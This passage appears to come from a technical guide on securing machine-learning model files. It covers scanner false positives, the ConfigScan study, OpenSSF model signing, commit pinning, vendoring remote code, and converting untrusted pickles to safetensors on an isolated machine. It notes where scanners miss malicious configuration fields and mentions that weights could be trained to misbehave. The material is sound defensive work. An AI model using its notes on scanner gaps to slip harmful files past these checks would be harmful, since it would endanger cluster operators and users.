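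The site can also mislabel harmless files. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a Keras model with a Lambda layer that did nothing, and the site labelled it "Unsafe" because of JFrog's result. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes JFrog's tool as designed to reduce false positives, since code in a model file isn't always malicious. Taking the most severe result helps when only one scanner recognises an attack, but it also means that a false positive from one scanner is enough to get a harmless file labelled unsafe.

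In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. An operator who uses the scan labels should check the individual results and treat "not a model" or "not a pickle" as no result.

### Scanning configuration files

Most scanners examine the weights, but a configuration file can also choose functions or point to code elsewhere. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents ConfigScan, a scanner for these files. It first uses simple rules to find setting names that contain words such as "file" or "url", values that look like paths or web addresses, and a `_name_or_path` setting that may refer to another repository.

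The researchers applied the rules to 150,000 Hugging Face repositories:

| Type of risk | Repositories flagged |
|---|---|
| Reading or writing files | 13,091 |
| Contacting a website | 1,324 |
| Loading from another repository | 35,761 |

Nearly a quarter of the repositories fell into the last group alone. Most of these references are probably harmless, since a fine-tuned model's settings may just record which model it came from.

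ConfigScan therefore passes the flagged settings to a language model, along with a summary of the code that people would run if they followed the repository's README. A second language model scores the answer, and the process repeats to remove mistakes. Ding and colleagues tried this on 1,000 of the flagged repositories. ConfigScan cleared 998, and a manual check confirmed this. The other two had settings that referred to unknown repositories.

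The test shows that a language model can remove many false alarms, but not that ConfigScan catches attacks. The researchers planted no malicious files, so they couldn't measure how many it misses. They call the two remaining configurations malicious, but describe only references to unknown repositories, not any harmful code there. ConfigScan's published rules also cover paths, addresses and repositories but not function names, so they wouldn't flag a Hydra `_target_` such as `builtins.print`.

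A configuration file is text, so an operator can also search it for `_target_`, `auto_map` and YAML tags that begin with `!!python/`. A match shows that the file refers to a function or to remote code, and a reviewer can then check which one. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because few people before February 2026 would have thought to search for `_attn_implementation_internal`, the field behind one of the Transformers flaws.

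### Signing a whole model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the result as a separate file. The model's own files stay as they are.
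3. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key, then hashes the files again and compares them with the manifest.

A single signature can cover the weights, settings, tokenizer and any Python files, which matters because an attacker needs to change only one of them. In the NeMo flaw, for example, the YAML file ran the code, so a signature on the weights alone wouldn't have revealed a change to the YAML file.

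The publisher can sign a model with an ordinary key or a certificate. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the publisher can instead log in to an existing account, which ties the signature to that account. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the user to enter the signer identity they expect. Without this step the check would prove little, since attackers can sign their own models too.

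Signing could have helped users detect the fake `privacy-filter` repository. If OpenAI had signed the original and users had checked for its signature, the copy would have failed the check because the impostor couldn't sign as OpenAI. But many of the people who downloaded the copy had presumably never looked at who owned the repository, so they might not have checked a signature either. Signing works better on a cluster, where the operator can make the loading program check every model. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard.

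A valid signature doesn't show that a file is harmless. Hugging Face makes the same point about its signed commits, which let publishers prove who uploaded a file. A publisher can sign a malicious pickle deliberately, or may sign one without knowing that someone has tampered with the training machine.

Signatures are more useful if the operator adds their own. A small team can review each model before it enters the cluster and sign the folder once satisfied. If the cluster loads only folders with the team's signature, it will reject any folder in which a file was swapped after the review. The signature is then as good a guide to safety as the review.

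### Pinning a revision

Pinning a model to a commit hash also keeps its files the same, but it doesn't identify the publisher. The two measures respond differently to the same events:

| Event | Pinned commit | Check for the publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases an improved version | User stays on the old version | Accepts the new version |
| A thief with the publisher's hub password uploads a malicious version | User stays on the old version | Rejects it, unless the thief can also sign |
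| The publisher uploads a malicious version | User stays on the old version | Accepts it |
| The version that the user chose was already malicious | Loads it | Accepts it if the publisher signed it |
| Someone edits the downloaded files | May not notice | Rejects them if the check runs before each load |

The last row is a reason to use both, since a signed manifest lets a program check the files again after the download.

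The operator also has to pin any other repository that the model uses, including those that its configuration files refer to. To find them, the operator can load the model once on a machine that has the pinned files but no internet access. The load fails if the model needs anything else. Running the model on a few inputs as well would test code that downloads something only when the model is in use.

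### Moving remote code into the software image

Most clusters start their jobs from a software image, a packaged set of programs and libraries that the operator has approved. If a model needs remote code, the operator can put that code in the image instead of letting each job download it:

1. Download the repository at a pinned commit.
2. Find the Python files that loading the model would import, including those they import in turn.
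3. Review these files and copy them into a package of the organisation's own.
4. Install the package in the image, and change the loading program to import the model class from there.
5. Load the weights with `trust_remote_code=False`.

The modeling file is then ordinary source code. It has a known location and an owner, and the image's hash covers it. On Linux, fapolicyd can recognise it as trusted if the package manager installed it. Jobs also no longer need to import Python from their users' caches, so the operator can block such imports for everyone.

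The operator may have little code to review. Based on counts by Siddiq and colleagues, repositories average about one and a half files that can run when a user loads the model. But a modeling file can be long, and a reviewer can miss things, especially code that acts only on certain inputs. The operator also has to maintain the package and review every update to it.

### Opening an untrusted pickle once

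If the operator only needs a pickle's weights, someone can open the file once in isolation, save the weights as safetensors and never let the pickle onto the cluster. The procedure is short:

1. Download the pickle at a pinned commit and record its hash.
2. Start a temporary virtual machine or container with no network access, passwords or access tokens. Give it read-only access to the pickle, along with an empty folder for the result.
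3. Load the pickle there and write out the weights.
4. Shut the machine down and delete everything except the result.
5. On another machine, open the result with the safetensors library, and compare the tensors' names and shapes with those that the model's code expects.
6. Copy the new file to the cluster, with settings and code that someone has reviewed.

For a state dict, step 3 takes a few lines:

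```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

state = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=False, map_location="cpu")
weights = {name: t.contiguous().clone() for name, t in state.items()}
save_file(weights, "out/model.safetensors")
```

The second-last line copies each tensor because safetensors doesn't allow tensors to share memory. If the file holds a whole model, the library that defines its classes must be on the temporary machine, and the program calls the model's `state_dict()` method to get the tensors. If the restricted unpickler accepts the file, the operator can set `weights_only=True` and keep the isolation as a second defence.

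Any code in the pickle runs during `torch.load`, before the program writes its output. The code has no access to credentials or a network, but it controls the process that writes the output. Step 5 therefore uses a separate machine and treats the output as an untrusted file. The safetensors library either reads the file as arrays or rejects it, without calling any function specified by the pickle.

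A container shares the host's operating-system kernel, so malicious code might escape through a kernel flaw. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is the better choice for a file already suspected of being malicious. Qin and colleagues used a Docker container to load PyTorch files of unknown type and find out which ones contained pickles.

The original pickle may still be unsafe to load elsewhere, even if nothing suspicious happens during the conversion. It may call a function that does something only on a machine with GPUs or with a particular company's name in its settings. The operator should use the converted file and keep the pickle off the cluster.

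Conversion also doesn't show that the weights are trustworthy. Malicious code could change them before the conversion program saves them, and a publisher could have trained a model to misbehave without putting any code in the file. Standard tests of the converted model would reveal serious damage, but probably not a change that affects only a few unusual inputs.

Hugging Face's conversion service does much the same job on the company's own machines. Converting files locally avoids having to trust that service, but the operator must maintain the isolated machine.

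### What conversion loses

Conversion works best for models that someone will run or fine-tune, because these uses need only the weights. It works less well for resuming a training run, because the converted file leaves out the optimizer's running averages, which make up more than half of the 980 GB checkpoint in the earlier example.

A fine-tuning job loses nothing by loading only the weights, because it creates a new optimizer anyway. A job that resumes training from the weights alone has to rebuild the optimizer's running averages, and training may be less stable until it has. It also loses its place in the learning-rate schedule and the training data, unless the program recorded these elsewhere. The resumed job won't produce the same model as an uninterrupted run.

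A team can also save the optimizer's running averages as safetensors, but then it has to test its own saving and loading code with every kind of optimizer it uses. Most teams will find it easier to keep training checkpoints in PyTorch's format and load them with the restricted unpickler, which accepts the dictionaries, numbers and tensors that make up an ordinary optimizer's state. The operator can also limit who can write to each job's checkpoints, so that one compromised account can't alter everyone's.

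Other safer formats have similar drawbacks. Anyone who resumes training from XGBoost's JSON has to supply settings such as `max_depth`, the maximum depth of each tree. Exporting a scikit-learn model to ONNX discards the original Python object, and Digregorio and colleagues note that the converter doesn't support many of the library's models. A team with an unsupported model may have to run it from its pickle. The model then has to stay isolated for as long as it is in use, with a network connection that carries only requests and responses.

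### Measures for each type of file

The table lists the most useful form of each measure. Signing and pinning work for every format, so their column lists the parts people are most likely to leave out.

| File | Scanning | Signing and pinning | Isolation or conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published PyTorch weights in a pickle | Helps decide what to inspect first, with many false alarms | The settings and code as well as the weights | Convert once to safetensors |
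| The cluster's own training checkpoints | Can reveal an unexpected import | A hash from the job that saved the file, which reveals later changes | Use the restricted unpickler; conversion takes extra code |
| Scikit-learn models in pickle or joblib | As for PyTorch pickles | The library version, since other versions may not load the file | Export to ONNX if possible; otherwise run in isolation |
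| Hydra and YAML files | Search for `_target_` and Python tags | The same manifest as the weights | Parse with `safe_load` and allow only listed targets |
| Remote code | Review by a person; most model scanners don't inspect Python source | `code_revision`, and any other repository that the model uses | Copy the reviewed code into the software image |
| `.keras` and skops | Check that the scanner supports the format | The library version, because older ones have known flaws | Load in isolation and extract the weights |
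| SavedModel | ModelScan flags operators that read or write files | All files in the model's folder | Run in isolation, since the operators act during use |
| ONNX | Look for custom operators | External data files and operator libraries | Usually unnecessary with standard operators and an up-to-date loader |
| Safetensors | Little to find, apart from settings in the metadata | The weights themselves, to detect altered numbers | Unnecessary for the weights |
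| GGUF | Inspect the chat template | The whole file, including the template | Run the template in Jinja's sandbox and keep the parser up to date |
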